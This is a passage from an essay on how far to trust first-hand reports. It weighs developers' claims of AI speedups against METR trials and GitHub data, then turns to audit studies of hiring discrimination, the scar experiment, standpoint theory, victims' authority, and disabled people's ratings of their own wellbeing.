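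Each developer had about eight tasks with AI and seven without to compare, but tasks vary so much that a 19% difference is hard to notice. Suppose AI slowed every developer by exactly 19%. A rough calculation from the width of the trial's confidence interval suggests that a developer who kept perfect records of fifteen such tasks, and adjusted for how hard each one was, would still find AI faster about 29% of the time.

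People also easily mistake effort for time. The recordings show that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it giving the AI instructions, waiting for it, checking its answers and doing nothing visible. One developer said that working with AI "felt like less effort", and two hours of supervising AI may well seem shorter than an hour and forty minutes of typing. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, perhaps because it made the work more pleasant.

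But judging time by effort cannot be the whole explanation. Another developer noticed no difference in effort. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a survey of technical workers, found almost no correlation (0.11) between how many hours people thought AI saved them and how it changed their mental load. If people judged time by effort, the two should be more closely related. People can also like a tool without believing it saves them much time. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), 86% of engineers were satisfied with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, but about 60% reported saving less than an hour a week. The developers in METR's trial may have been largely repeating their expectations, since their estimate of the speedup moved only from 24% before the trial to 20% after it.

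Practice with the tool might have taught the developers more, and at first the trial seemed to support this. The only developer who reported more than 50 hours' experience with Cursor worked about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer admitted misreporting their experience, which was over 100 hours. AI had slowed that developer down, and including their tasks reduces the apparent gain among experienced users to roughly zero.

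Programmers can also underestimate how much AI helps. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes an earlier trial in which programmers had to build a simple web server as fast as they could. Those with Copilot finished 56% faster but guessed they had gained about 35%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). In both trials, programmers with AI believed it had made them faster, but they were right in only one. A programmer's belief that AI makes them faster is therefore weak evidence that it does, though the larger estimate came from the trial with the larger benefit.

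### A follow-up that lost its participants

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers were starting to use agents, AI systems that can carry out long tasks with little supervision. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI.

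The 57 developers who took part worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI changed task times by −18% (interval −38% to +9%) for ten developers from the first trial and by −4% (interval −15% to +9%) for the 47 new developers. Both estimates suggest that AI saved time, but neither rules out a small slowdown.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared using AI to taking an Uber, and working without it to "trying to get across the city walking". One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard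 to say how long any one task had taken. METR concluded that its estimate of the speedup was unreliable and probably too low.

This error can be large. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to half an hour each. This reduces the total from 20 hours to 14, a saving of 30%. But if the developer withholds the four tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will show no benefit. Programmers also always know when the AI is switched off, unlike the patients in the heart-drug trial, who could not tell whether they were taking a placebo.

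The trial had therefore lost many of the people and tasks for which programmers expected the largest gains. Those expectations might have been wrong again, so researchers cannot simply add the expected gains to the measured speedup. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) found a 6% speedup across all the data. The speedup was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This suggests the forecasts were somewhat informative, although TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a large gap. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the most favourable cases in the data. This raised the estimated speedup to about 20%, which TFD offered as a rough illustration, not a best guess.

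The 19% slowdown describes the tools of early 2025 and should not be applied to those of late 2026. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than it had a year before. The first trial is too old to refute a programmer who reported a speedup in 2026, and the newer trial lost the participants who could have shown how large the speedup was. The 18% saving estimated for the returning developers is close to the 20% that the original group claimed in the first trial, so their belief may have since come true. But they were wrong to be confident of it in early 2025, when AI was slowing them down.

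### Writing more code and releasing more software

Researchers can also study AI's effects without asking anyone to give it up. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised:

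| Measure | Increase after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Saved changes to code ("commits") | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 30% |

In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, though activity in the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. The data leave out most software that companies build for their own use.

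Programmers may be reporting their experience accurately even though releases have risen so much less than code. In MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer says developers report finishing a full day's work within minutes. Suppose a project takes five days, one for writing code and four for planning, reviewing and testing. If AI cuts the coding to minutes, the project still takes about four days, a saving of 20%. A programmer who remembers how quickly the coding went can easily overestimate how much faster the whole project was.

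AI tools also create work for other people. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied about 700 firms and found that adopting AI agents increased code output by 20–30%, depending on the measure. The number of completed jobs did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase above 12%. Reviews took longer, and more of the code needed revision. In the survey reported in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, 55% of respondents had dealt with material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took an average of 1.6 hours a week. A programmer who says that AI saves five hours a week may be right about their own hours but not know how much time reviewers spend on the code.

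### Comparing reports with measurements in 2026

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, found that self-reports and companies selling the tools reported the largest gains, while independent measurements showed the smallest. The highest and lowest figures were about 70 percentage points apart. Timing may explain part of that gap. METR (2026), reporting on its own survey, notes that most of the relevant experiments used tools from 2024 or earlier, while most surveys came later, when the tools were better. METR knows of only one field experiment that compared self-reports with measurements for the same people, its own trial from early 2025.

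METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. Both answers can be honest, because people also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in one hour instead of three, but would never have bothered to make it by hand. Epoch AI, a research group, similarly argues that comparing the time spent coding with AI to the time needed to write all the same code by hand overstates the gain, because programmers wouldn't have written some of that code without AI.

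METR had some evidence that the highest answers were exaggerated. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have corrected their estimates because they knew about the first trial, or they may have overcorrected. METR leaned weakly towards the first explanation.

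Another method uses a language model's estimate instead of the programmer's. METR (2026) gave a model 5,305 records of work that seven METR staff had done with an AI agent, and had it estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The estimates implied that AI had made these tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast. The researcher who ran the analysis treated this as a soft upper limit and believed the true productivity gain was substantially lower. A model can apply one standard to everyone's work, but its estimates, like the programmers', aren't based on observing the same work done without AI.

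METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on November 30, 2026, tries to avoid the problems of the second trial. METR gave every participant the same task, speeding up a program that trains an AI model, and randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Nobody had to work without AI, and participants could not withhold the tasks on which it helped most. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot with a single task, and because it compared two AI models, it did not measure how much time either saves over working without AI.

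## First-hand experience of discrimination and injustice

A rejected job applicant never sees how the employer would have treated the same application from someone of another race. Some applicants may therefore blame discrimination for a rejection that had another cause, while others experience discrimination without knowing it.

Suppose a Black applicant says that an interviewer ended their meeting after ten minutes and that this was humiliating. The applicant adds that the interviewer did it because of race, that firms in the town do this all the time, and that the law should punish them. The applicant is an excellent witness to how long the meeting lasted, and nobody is better placed to say how it felt. The interviewer's motive is much harder to know, unless a remark revealed it. How common such treatment is depends on interviews the applicant did not attend. What the law should do also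 depends on other people's interests and on what punishment would achieve.

### What rejected applicants cannot see

Pager and Western (2012) point out that job applicants have very little information for judging an employer's decision. Applicants usually don't know who else applied or exactly what the employer needed, so many victims of discrimination never find out. Hiring featured much more heavily in American discrimination claims in the 1970s than it did by 2012, when claims were far more likely to concern dismissal or treatment at work. That change is poor evidence that employers had stopped discriminating in hiring, because applicants, unlike employees, can't see how a firm treats the people around them.

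Researchers can make the missing comparison with an audit study. They send employers matched applicants who differ only in race or another trait, and compare the responses. In some audits, trained testers apply in person. In others, called correspondence studies, the researchers send applications from fictitious applicants.

*Discrimination in a Low-Wage Labor Market* (Pager, Western and Bonikowski, 2009) describes an experiment in which white, Black and Latino testers with equivalent résumés applied for hundreds of the same entry-level jobs. Black testers were half as likely as white testers to get a callback or a job offer. Black and Latino testers with clean records did no better than white testers who presented themselves as just out of prison.

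The testers also reported how employers had treated them. Their accounts showed racial bias diverting applicants at several stages of hiring, which a count of offers alone would not reveal. Testers may notice bias more readily if they expect it, so their impressions are weaker evidence than the difference in callbacks. But the researchers could compare each account with that of a matched applicant who had applied to the same employer.

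Even discrimination on this scale is hard to recognise in a particular case. Suppose that employers respond favourably to 30% of white applicants and 15% of equally qualified Black applicants, and that any employer who would respond favourably to a Black applicant would also do so to a white one. A Black applicant who applies for 100 jobs gets 85 rejections. A white applicant would have received 70 of these too, so race explains the other 15, but a standard rejection letter doesn't show which 15 they are. The Black applicant would be wrong about 70 rejections if they blamed race for all of them, and about 15 if they never blamed race.

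One rejection is also weak evidence that local employers discriminate at all. If white applicants with the same résumé succeed 30% of the time, a Black applicant's chance of rejection is 70% under equal treatment and 85% under discrimination that halves Black applicants' chances, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. Three favourable responses to 20 applications would be stronger evidence of discrimination, with a ratio of about 3.4, which raises a 50% belief to 77%. But an applicant needs to know the white success rate to calculate these ratios, and that is the sort of figure an audit provides.

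No one could detect smaller gaps from personal experience. HR Brew's *Assumed white job applicants receive 9.5% more interview offers on average* (2024) describes a very large American experiment in which applicants with typically white names got 9.5% more interview offers than those with typically Black names. If 25% of applications with typically white names led to an interview offer, about 22.8% of those with typically Black names would. At those rates, it would take roughly 3,100 applications from each group for the expected gap to reach twice its standard error.

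Employers can also differ greatly from the average. At the worst companies in that experiment, the gap was 23%. The economist Patrick Kline and his colleagues studied large American employers and found that the most discriminatory fifth of firms accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. If each firm received the same number of applications, Black applicants lost nearly four times as many contacts, on average, at a firm in that fifth as at a firm outside it. Two honest applicants who tried different firms could therefore have had very different experiences. Scott Alexander considered luck with employers too weak to explain the opposite reports he received from women in technology. These results concern race and first contacts, so they do not refute him, but they show that luck with employers can matter considerably.

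Discrimination also varies between occupations. Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) sent 36,880 applications to 9,220 job advertisements for new graduates. For management jobs, Black and Hispanic men and Black and white women got 28–43% fewer callbacks than white men with otherwise identical applications. Braun and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which discrimination increases as hiring depends more on subjective judgement. If they are right, applicants are most likely to face discrimination where the employer's reasons are hardest for them to check.

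Audits can also overstate or understate discrimination if employers believe that qualities missing from a résumé vary more in one group than in another. When David Neumark and his co-author corrected earlier results for this, the estimates for housing held up, but just over half of those for jobs fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. The correction affects how to interpret a gap in callbacks, but employers still answered matching applications differently.

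Audits also don't show clearly why employers discriminate. As *The "Big Two" in Hiring Discrimination* explains, an employer may dislike a group, or may assume that its members are less productive on average and avoid the risk of hiring one. Both employers would reject the same résumé. An applicant who heard the employer explain the decision might know more about the motive than a researcher with 30,000 applications.

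### The scar experiment

People can also see reactions that are not there. In *Perceptions of the Impact of Negatively Valued Physical Characteristics on Social Interaction* (1980), Kleck and Strenta describe an experiment in which 24 women at an American college each talked to a stranger for about six minutes. Eight believed the stranger had read that they had a mild allergy, and another eight that they had mild epilepsy.

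The remaining eight believed they had a large scar on one cheek. The experimenter applied it with theatrical make-up and let each woman see it in a hand mirror. He then said that he had to moisturise the scar to stop it cracking, and secretly removed it while pretending to do so. The strangers were two students working for the researchers, who had told them to behave the same way with everyone. They saw no scar, read nothing about allergies or epilepsy, and did not know the purpose of the experiment. Afterwards the women rated the stranger on scales of 14 points:

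| What the women rated | Allergy | Epilepsy | Scar |
|---|---|---|---|
| How tense the stranger was | 2.4 | 7.1 | 8.0 |
| How attractive the stranger found them | 8.6 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| How patronising the stranger was | 1.9 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| How much eye contact the stranger made | 12.0 | 10.4 | 11.8 |

Of the four differences, only those in tension and attractiveness were too large to put down to chance. The women then watched a video of the stranger and pointed out anything they thought was a reaction to their condition. Those who believed they had a scar mentioned the stranger's gaze more often than the allergy group did, although the two groups rated eye contact almost the same.

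Perhaps the women who expected a bad reaction behaved awkwardly and made the stranger tense, much as the waiter's hunches about tips came true because he acted on them. To test this, Kleck and Strenta showed the videos to 32 other women. They told half of them that the person off screen had a scar and the other half that she had an allergy, regardless of which video they were watching. The viewers' ratings varied with what they had been told, with no detectable effect of which video they saw. This suggests that expectations changed how people interpreted the stranger's behaviour more than they changed the behaviour itself.

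The women might also have reported what they thought the experimenter wanted. In a further study of 30 women, one group received instructions hinting that an allergy affected how others behaved. Judges rated how much effect each woman described, again out of 14. The average was 2.5 for this group, 2.2 for women who received the ordinary allergy instructions and 5.0 for those who believed the stranger had read about epilepsy. A hint from the experimenter was therefore not enough to produce the effect.

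That study replicated the main epilepsy result, though the women's ratings of the stranger no longer differed clearly between the groups. It did not repeat the scar condition. *Physical Disability and the Perception of Social Interaction* (Strenta and Kleck, 1984) found that observers examined a video in finer detail, and concentrated on nonverbal behaviour, if they thought the woman on screen believed she was talking to someone with a facial scar. This helps explain the original result but does not replicate it with new scar wearers. Eight women are too few to settle much without an independent replication.

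The experiment also cannot show how far to trust a real report of discrimination. No stranger ever saw a scar, so every reaction the women attributed to it was a false alarm. Calculating a likelihood ratio would require knowing how often people notice real reactions as well, which the experiment could not measure. The women did have some reason to expect a reaction. *The Effect of Visible Facial Difference on Personal Space* notes earlier research in which members of the public kept further away from people with visible differences.

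Kleck and Strenta warned against applying their results to people with permanent disabilities, who may have learned to test whether a reaction is really about the disability. Their paper also explains why such testing is difficult. A man with one arm cannot see how the same strangers would treat him if he had two. He can compare how different people treat him, but if nearly everyone is slightly awkward, he cannot tell whether they would have been awkward anyway. Someone who wonders about the effect of their race has the same problem.

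### Social position and standpoints

People who face discrimination often know more about it than others do. Standpoint theory, which feminist thinkers developed from Marxist ideas, holds that people's social position affects what they can know. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, gives the example of someone trying to find out whether a philosophy department is sexist. A woman who works there will probably give a more accurate answer than a man.

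Tilton gives several reasons for this. People who are badly treated have direct evidence of it. They also notice when a stereotype of their group does not fit them or the people they know, and they have more to gain from understanding what is going on. Members of a favoured group may see little of this evidence, partly because others hide it from them. A sexist professor may behave well when male colleagues are watching, and people with little power may pretend to fit a stereotype to avoid trouble.

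Standpoint theorists distinguish a social position, which everyone has, from a standpoint, which is a critical understanding of how social arrangements put a group at a disadvantage. Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, uses night workers as an example of a shared social position. Night workers in Seattle and Kansas City share knowledge that day workers lack, such as what it is like to live with an inverted sleep schedule. Nobody gets a standpoint automatically. A night worker can be tired for twenty years without understanding who decides the shifts, or why. Many standpoint theorists say that people achieve a standpoint through reflection, discussion and political struggle.

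This distinction explains how members of a disadvantaged group can disagree about their own treatment. But someone has to decide which of them have achieved a standpoint, and the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright objects that the test can become whether people agree with academics. He would instead define a group's standpoint as the view that would win a majority vote among its members. Milanovich replies that the vote would count unexamined beliefs that an unjust society had helped to shape.

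Both have a point. A theorist who can dismiss every dissenter as lacking a standpoint will never find contrary evidence in the group. A majority vote avoids this problem, and a good survey could estimate its result, but the survey would show only what members believe about their treatment. They could still be wrong about its causes, as most cardiologists were about heart drugs.

### Finding out what to measure

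First-hand reports can tell researchers what to look for, even when they cannot show how common a problem is. Sexual harassment is a well-known example. Before the term existed, surveys could not ask about it by name, and a woman who complained had no accepted name for what had happened to her. Women from various walks of life developed the idea by comparing their experiences.

Philosophers disagree about what the new term contributed. Miranda Fricker argues that women could not make full sense of their experience without it. Her central example is the case of Carmita Wood. According to Brancazio and Levy in *Do We Still Need Experts?*, another philosopher, Mason, replies that Wood sought support from other women *because* she understood what was happening, and that the name only made it easier to tell others. On either view, the reports came before any systematic study could count such cases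 under that name.

Tilton cites similar examples. Disabled people can tell an architect which designs do not work for them. Women who did paid work all day and housework all evening had good reason to ask whether this arrangement was due to nature or custom. Their experience could not answer that question, but someone who had never cooked dinner after a day at work was less likely to ask it.

### Govier on the authority of victims

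Courts in many places hear victim impact statements, in which victims describe how a crime has affected them. In *Reflections on the authority of personal experience*, Govier (2013) examines the argument that victims deserve special authority because only they know what they went through.

Govier begins with the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who asked when a person should believe reports of miracles. Hume weighed the witness's trustworthiness, including both competence and honesty, against the plausibility of the claim. Govier extends this test to people's own experiences. Someone who seems to see a miracle should ask whether excitement or vanity might have misled them, just as they would ask about another witness.

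Even people's reports of their own feelings can be wrong. Govier imagines feeling a surge of anger when an attractive woman hugs her husband. A friend suggests that she is jealous, and on reflection she agrees. The friend is right, but it is still up to Govier to accept the correction.

Govier then discusses *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, an essay in which the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that a creature is conscious if and only if there is something it is like to be that creature. A person could know everything about how bats behave and still not know what it is like to be one. Nagel thought people could know what it is like to be someone sufficiently similar to themselves. Govier thinks his argument rules this out, since each person has only one point of view. For example, she doesn't know what pineapple tastes like even to her closest friend.

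Govier accepts that a victim has knowledge that nobody else can have. But she calls it "the raw edge of consciousness" and argues that very little follows from it. A victim can know what an assault was like without knowing how responsible the attacker was, how long the sentence should be, whether the attacker has truly repented, which medical treatment would work best or how to prevent other assaults. Answering such questions requires law, science and attention to the rights of other people. Govier considers it a fallacy to conclude that victims are authorities on these questions because they have unique knowledge of their suffering.

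She still thinks others should listen to victims. Following the philosopher Marianne Janack, she treats this partly as a matter of respect between equals, since people have often ignored oppressed groups' accounts of their own lives. For example, people once treated doctors, rather than pregnant women, as the authorities on the troubles of early pregnancy. On this view, a victim can have a right to be heard but no right to decide the sentence.

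Govier's argument succeeds against the inference she describes, but victims usually know more than what their suffering was like. Someone who has reported a rape may know that the police lost the evidence, or that the court changed the date of the trial four times. Others can check these events, and they are directly relevant to policy.

The law professor Rachel López (2025), in *Experiential Expertise in Law*, makes a stronger claim for such knowledge. Terrell Carter and Kempis Songster, with whom she writes about prisons, were sentenced to life without parole, and she regards them as experts on how the system works. She agrees that experience alone does not make someone an expert, any more than a flower-arranging class makes someone a botanist, but her co-authors also spent decades reading and thinking about their situation with other prisoners.

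That makes them much better informed than most people about how a prison runs. Their experience is weaker evidence that a policy they propose would work. Men who have discussed prison together for decades may share mistaken beliefs, and none of them has seen how the same prison would run under different rules.

### Chamberlain's case for deferring

The philosopher James Chamberlain (2024, *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*) thinks that outsiders should often accept insiders' moral claims as well as their reports of events. He describes teaching philosophy in an English prison in 2022, where a prisoner he calls Nick said he had not been offered a boiled egg in several years inside and that this was a real injustice. Chamberlain believed him, although he could not fully explain why it was unjust and suspected that the kitchen had sensible reasons.

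Chamberlain's argument starts from the way small harms accumulate. Going without boiled eggs is trivial for a free person, but it may be humiliating for a prisoner who has lost control over almost everything else. Outsiders who have not lived with the other harms cannot easily judge how much this one adds, so if they rely on imagination, they will tend to underestimate the injustice. Chamberlain concludes that outsiders have a duty to defer to marginalised people's moral testimony about their own marginalisation, unless they have good reason not to.

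He borrows a story from the philosopher Karen Jones to show why this can be reasonable. Peter sincerely opposes racism and sexism but is bad at recognising them. His female flatmates tell him that three men in the house are racist and sexist and should leave. If the women have judged carefully, Peter should believe them and act on it even if he can't see it. But if they have accused only the non-white men, he should consider whether a racist stereotype has influenced them, and perhaps investigate before deciding.

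Chamberlain would not require people like Nick to give reasons first. He cites research by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, in which people condemned strange but harmless acts, could not say why and refused to change their minds. Chamberlain takes this as a sign that people often cannot explain their moral judgements, even good ones. But Haidt's results also show that people can hold a moral judgement firmly when they have no good reason to offer for it. Someone's inability to explain a sense of injustice is therefore little evidence for or against it.

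Chamberlain also appeals to history. Disabled people recognised what was wrong with institutional care before philosophers did, and other groups have often been right about injustices that outsiders failed to see. These successes are important, but they don't show how often such groups are right, because they leave out any complaints that turned out to be mistaken.

His practical advice is more cautious than the word "defer" suggests. He wants philosophers to begin by trusting marginalised people, then work with them over a long period to examine what both sides believe. He accepts that they will sometimes find there was no injustice. This is a good way to avoid dismissing a complaint too early, but it gives a judge or minister less guidance when prisoners disagree with one another or when the remedy would burden someone else.

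### The harm of disbelief

Refusing to believe someone can also do harm. Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for giving people less credibility because of prejudice about who they are. Brancazio and Levy's examples include jurors who disbelieve a woman because they think women exaggerate, and doctors who undertreat patients' pain because they don't take the patients' word for it. These patients suffer both from the pain and from the doctor's refusal to treat them as equals.

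Prejudice also makes the listener's beliefs less accurate. Suppose a patient's report of severe pain has a likelihood ratio of 20, but a prejudiced doctor treats it as 2. If the doctor was 50% sure beforehand that the patient was in severe pain, the report raises this to 67%, when it should have raised it to 95%. A doctor who gives every patient's report a low ratio may be too sceptical, but is not committing this particular injustice.

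Brancazio and Levy argue that a person may lack the ideas needed to describe a harm fully, so that accepting their words at face value leaves the real problem untouched. An expert who offers a different description might help, or might be talking over them yet again. This dilemma is mainly about what an experience means. If a patient says that her arm hurts, a doctor who diagnoses a fracture adds to her report without contradicting it.

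### What outsiders can learn

Even if people learn about injustice by suffering it, Tilton thinks it is mistaken and harmful to conclude that outsiders cannot understand it and should keep quiet. She calls this conclusion the strong epistemic disadvantage thesis, and derives it from two claims that some standpoint theorists accept. The first is that only members of a marginalised group can achieve its standpoint, and the second is that people without that standpoint cannot know important things about the group's oppression. Together, the claims imply that privileged people are bound to remain ignorant of these things.

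Tilton rejects the claim that only members of a marginalised group can achieve its standpoint, and compares the work of two white feminists of the 1970s to show why. Susan Brownmiller's 1975 book on rape was groundbreaking, but Angela Davis, a Black feminist, criticised it for drawing on the myth that Black men are especially likely to be rapists. Gerda Lerner had already attacked that myth in 1972 and explained how it also harmed Black women. Brownmiller's race may help explain her mistake, but Lerner's work shows that a white feminist could avoid it.

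The belief that outsiders cannot learn also gives them an excuse. If their ignorance is inevitable, nobody can blame them for it, and admitting it can even make them seem modest. The work of explaining and opposing injustice then falls on the people who suffer most from it. Tilton recommends that outsiders read what these people have written, talk with them, and question stereotypes about them. She warns that well-meaning people who do a little of this can greatly overestimate how much they understand. Achieving a standpoint is a matter of degree, and she offers no test for who has done enough.

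Brancazio and Levy accept that outsiders can in principle learn a great deal, but think it usually takes years of immersion. Someone who wears a burka for a day to see how strangers react knows they can take it off in the evening, and this changes the experience. They also think that lived experience affects what people can infer from a fact they all know. Lerner's example is consistent with their view, since one successful outsider shows only that understanding is possible.

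How much an outsider can learn depends on the subject. A white reader of the audit studies may know more about how often employers reject Black applicants unfairly than a Black applicant who has been turned down fifty times. But the same reader may have no idea how those fifty rejections affect someone's willingness to apply again, and would do better to ask the applicant than to guess.

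## Judgements of value: disability, taste and ethics

No later event settles whether a life is going well, a wine is excellent or a lie was wrong, as the next day's weather settles a forecast. People who disagree about such evaluative claims often disagree about what would make one true, so nobody can score a track record of them as Tetlock scored political forecasts. Experience may still deserve weight here, but a listener needs other ways to judge how much.

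### How disabled people rate their lives

Researchers have questioned both people who live with disability and people who only imagine it. For *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% described their quality of life as good or excellent, although most outsiders would have thought their daily lives undesirable.

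The Independent Living Institute lists similar research on spinal cord injuries. In one study, three quarters of the injured people rated their quality of life as good or excellent. In another, from 1990, patients in rehabilitation rated themselves about as depressed as the general population, but hospital staff consistently overestimated how depressed they were, despite having worked with such patients.

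Disabled people may be less happy than everyone else. In a 1978 study by Brickman and colleagues, 29 people with spinal cord injuries rated their happiness at 2.96 out of 5 about a year after their injury. This was above the midpoint of 2.5 but far below the 4.41 they remembered from before the accident. Hiller (2023), in *How Does Disability Affect Wellbeing?*, points out that the study did not find that accident victims soon return to their old level of happiness, although people often cite it as proof that they do.

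In most of the research Hiller reviewed, disabled people in rich countries were mostly satisfied with their lives, but less satisfied than other people. In New Zealand in 2023, 61% of disabled people rated their lives at 7 or more out of 10, compared with 81% of non-disabled people, according to Figure.NZ's *Overall life satisfaction among people aged 15 and over in New Zealand*. Surveys that follow the same people for years are better evidence, because they record how satisfied people were before they became disabled. In a German survey of this type, which Richard Lucas analysed in 2007, satisfaction fell when people became disabled and had not recovered five years later. Even after he adjusted for employment and income, it was half a standard deviation below its starting level.

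Individuals can vary widely around these averages. If disabled people's ratings average half a standard deviation below everyone else's, and both follow bell curves of the same width, a randomly chosen disabled person will still be more satisfied than a randomly chosen non-disabled person about 36% of the time. Some studies found that adults with cerebral palsy or spina bifida, which people have from birth, were as satisfied as other adults.

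Part of the gap comes from how societies treat disabled people. In a British study from 2020, differences in social circumstances accounted for 73% of the gap. Hiller doubts that prejudice and poor provision explain all of it, because pain and lost sleep also make people's lives worse. He mentions that he has had chronic migraines for decades and finds it hard to see them as a neutral difference.

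### Barnes's case for believing the testimony

In *Precis of The Minority Body*, a summary of her 2016 book, the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that physical disability is neutral. It makes someone physically unusual but does not by itself make their life better or worse. Whether it is good or bad for them depends on what it is combined with, so she can accept that disability harms many people. Much of her case rests on disabled people who say that they value being disabled.

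Critics reply that these people have adaptive preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) traces the idea to Aesop's fox, who cannot reach some grapes and decides they must be sour. Similarly, someone who can no longer walk might stop wanting to, and then report being content. Barnes answers that this assumes the person has settled for something worse, which is the point in dispute. She adds that the same reasoning would dismiss too much testimony. Men cannot give birth, but nobody concludes that a man who is content with this is deceiving himself. She thinks people who dismiss disabled people's testimony often commit what Fricker calls testimonial injustice.

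Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, argues that neither of the usual definitions of adaptive preference justifies distrusting disabled people's reports as a group. Anyone who doubts a report would need a reason to suspect that particular report.

How much a report should be believed also depends on what it claims. Marsh (2019), in *What’s Wrong with “You Say You’re Happy, but ... ” Reasoning?*, imagines a deaf woman called Anita. If she says that she values being deaf, she is in a far better position to know than a stranger who imagines her life as a nightmare. If she says that she is no worse off than she would have been with hearing, she is comparing her life with one she has not lived. A hearing man who feels sure that deafness would have made him miserable has the same problem.

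If Anita says that disabled people in general are no worse off, she is also speaking for people who disagree with her. Marsh quotes Ellen Painter Dollar, who has a condition that makes her bones break easily. Dollar accepts that living with it can bring wisdom and love, but insists that "the disorder itself is not good".

A study of kidney patients supports Marsh's point about comparisons. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) collected reports of mood from dialysis patients and healthy people during their everyday lives. They found no evidence that the patients were less happy, though healthy people who imagined being on dialysis expected it to make them less happy. The patients seem to have made a similar mistake, because the British Psychological Society reports that they thought their mood would have been much better if they had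 never become ill. They had not experienced the same years without dialysis, so they could only imagine that side of the comparison.

Some philosophers argue against Barnes without relying on testimony about happiness. They say that if disability were neutral, causing it should be no worse than curing it, yet almost everyone thinks it is wrong to disable someone. Kahane and Savulescu defend this objection in *Disability and mere difference*. Barnes replies that disabling people without their consent interferes with their lives and forces them through a difficult transition, which would be wrong even if they ended up equally well off. In cases without such interference or transition, she suspects that people think causing disability is wrong only because they already believe disability is bad. If so, their intuition is not independent evidence for that belief.

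The two sides have moved closer together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers now claim that disability typically has no effect on well-being, and many on both sides accept that it is good for some people, bad for others and often somewhat bad on average. In *New Podcast Release* (Bold Reasoning with Peter Singer), Barnes said that she somewhat regrets her terminology of "mere difference" versus "bad difference". In *How Disability Affects Well-being* (Blog of the APA, 2025), Hiller wrote that he agrees with much of her later work but has more confidence than she does in the surveys.

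### Adaptation or a changed scale

Suppose a woman rates her life at 8 out of 10 before an accident that paralyses her legs, at 4 soon afterwards and at 7 two years later. She may really feel better. She may have given up some of her old ambitions and be content with less. Or she may be using the numbers differently, so that 7 now means "good for someone in my position", which psychologists call scale recalibration.

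Researchers can reduce the problem by asking people how they feel at a particular moment, as Riis and colleagues did, rather than to sum up their lives. They can also ask people to rank a condition against other misfortunes, since a ranking does not depend on what anyone means by "7". In *Are they really that happy?*, Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2008) devised a test for patients with lung disease or diabetes and ruled out recalibration as the explanation for their ratings. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* also concludes that recalibration cannot be the main reason why patients and healthy people disagree. Healthy people imagining a disability think about what it would change and forget how much of their lives would stay the same.

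Recalibration can also hide a real improvement. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* describes patients who were recovering from surgery but reported no gain in quality of life. They may have felt better but also raised their standard for what counted as good.

People may answer a different question from the one the researcher meant to ask. *A Matter of Taste?* describes people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body. When interviewers asked about their quality of life, they talked about the good things they could still experience, without weighing them against the bad. A survey would record such an answer as a judgement of the person's whole life.

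Lowered expectations are harder to interpret. *Happily Hopeless*, a study by Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, followed patients for six months after a colostomy, an operation that reroutes the bowel to an opening in the abdomen. Patients with a permanent colostomy adapted to it, while those whose colostomy might be reversed did not, even though they had better prospects. Giving up hope of returning to normal may therefore have helped patients to be happy.

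Further measurements could confirm that these patients were happier, but could not settle whether they were better off. Someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasant experiences would say they were, and someone who thinks it consists of satisfied desires would probably agree. Others think friendship, knowledge or achievement is good for people whether or not they want it, and would want to know what the patients' lives contained.

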